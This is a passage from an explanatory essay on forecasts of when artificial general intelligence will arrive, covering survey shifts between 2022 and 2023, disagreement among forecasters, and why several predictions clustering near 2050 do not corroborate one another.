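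Forecasts of AGI have more often been too early. In 1965, Simon and Good both wrongly expected machines to match or surpass people within decades. Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It didn't arrive, but we can infer very little about their accuracy from that, because they had considered it unlikely.

Researchers' long-range forecasts also don't seem closely connected to their short-range ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for 32 narrower milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were released between the surveys, may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their estimates of how soon it would master any particular skill.

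Disagreement among forecasters also limits accuracy. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters and concluded that all had moved their estimates earlier in recent years, but that none was reliable enough to confirm or rule out AGI before 2030.

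The forecasting record gives some reason to move the AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute dates earlier. The AI Impacts answers are almost two years old, and researchers who replied today would probably give a date before 2042. Any estimate of how much earlier would be a guess, because the recent misses concern mathematics and software, where computers can often check the answer, while both definitions also cover work whose quality is much harder to check.

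### Why dates near 2050 don't confirm one another

*¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a Spanish-language news report from Vive USA, mentions the 2023 survey's date of 2047 and, soon after, Kurzweil's 2045. Adding the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 and the curve fitters' 2052 makes it look as though four separate methods give nearly the same date.

The forecasts near 2050 estimate different things, so their closeness doesn't make any of them more believable, even if their sources of error differ. Kurzweil's 2045 is for people extending their own minds, 2047 is for machines that can do every task, 2050 is for a panel's agreement about AI at professional work, and 2052 is for a curve fitted to population and stock prices. The population curve has turned out to be wrong, but that gives AI researchers no reason to change their estimates.

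The forecasts no longer agree when they are compared on the same event. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, 13 years before the AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task and 21 years before the panel's conditional median. If the dates near 2050 were all correct, events would also happen in an odd order. People would multiply their own intelligence millions of times over in 2045, five years before a panel agreed that AI had caught up with human professionals.

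A list of dates close to 2050 also omits forecasts far from it. The survey that gave 2047 also gave 2116, the next edition gave 2042 and 2098, and Nordhaus's trend in capital's share of income points to about 2100. With dates spread this widely, some will fall within a few years of any year between 2030 and 2060.

The dates may also cluster because people tend to forecast a similar number of years ahead. Anyone who answered "in 25 to 30 years" at any time between 2012 and 2026 would have named a year between 2037 and 2056. The forecasters also aren't independent, since many have read the same books and seen the same earlier surveys. Müller and Bostrom kept the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of their questionnaire so that respondents wouldn't associate it with particular groups or opinions.

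The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question about a single event in the same weeks. Both groups gave it an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and their conditional medians are only three years apart. This agreement makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of who was in the group, although both groups could share the same mistake.
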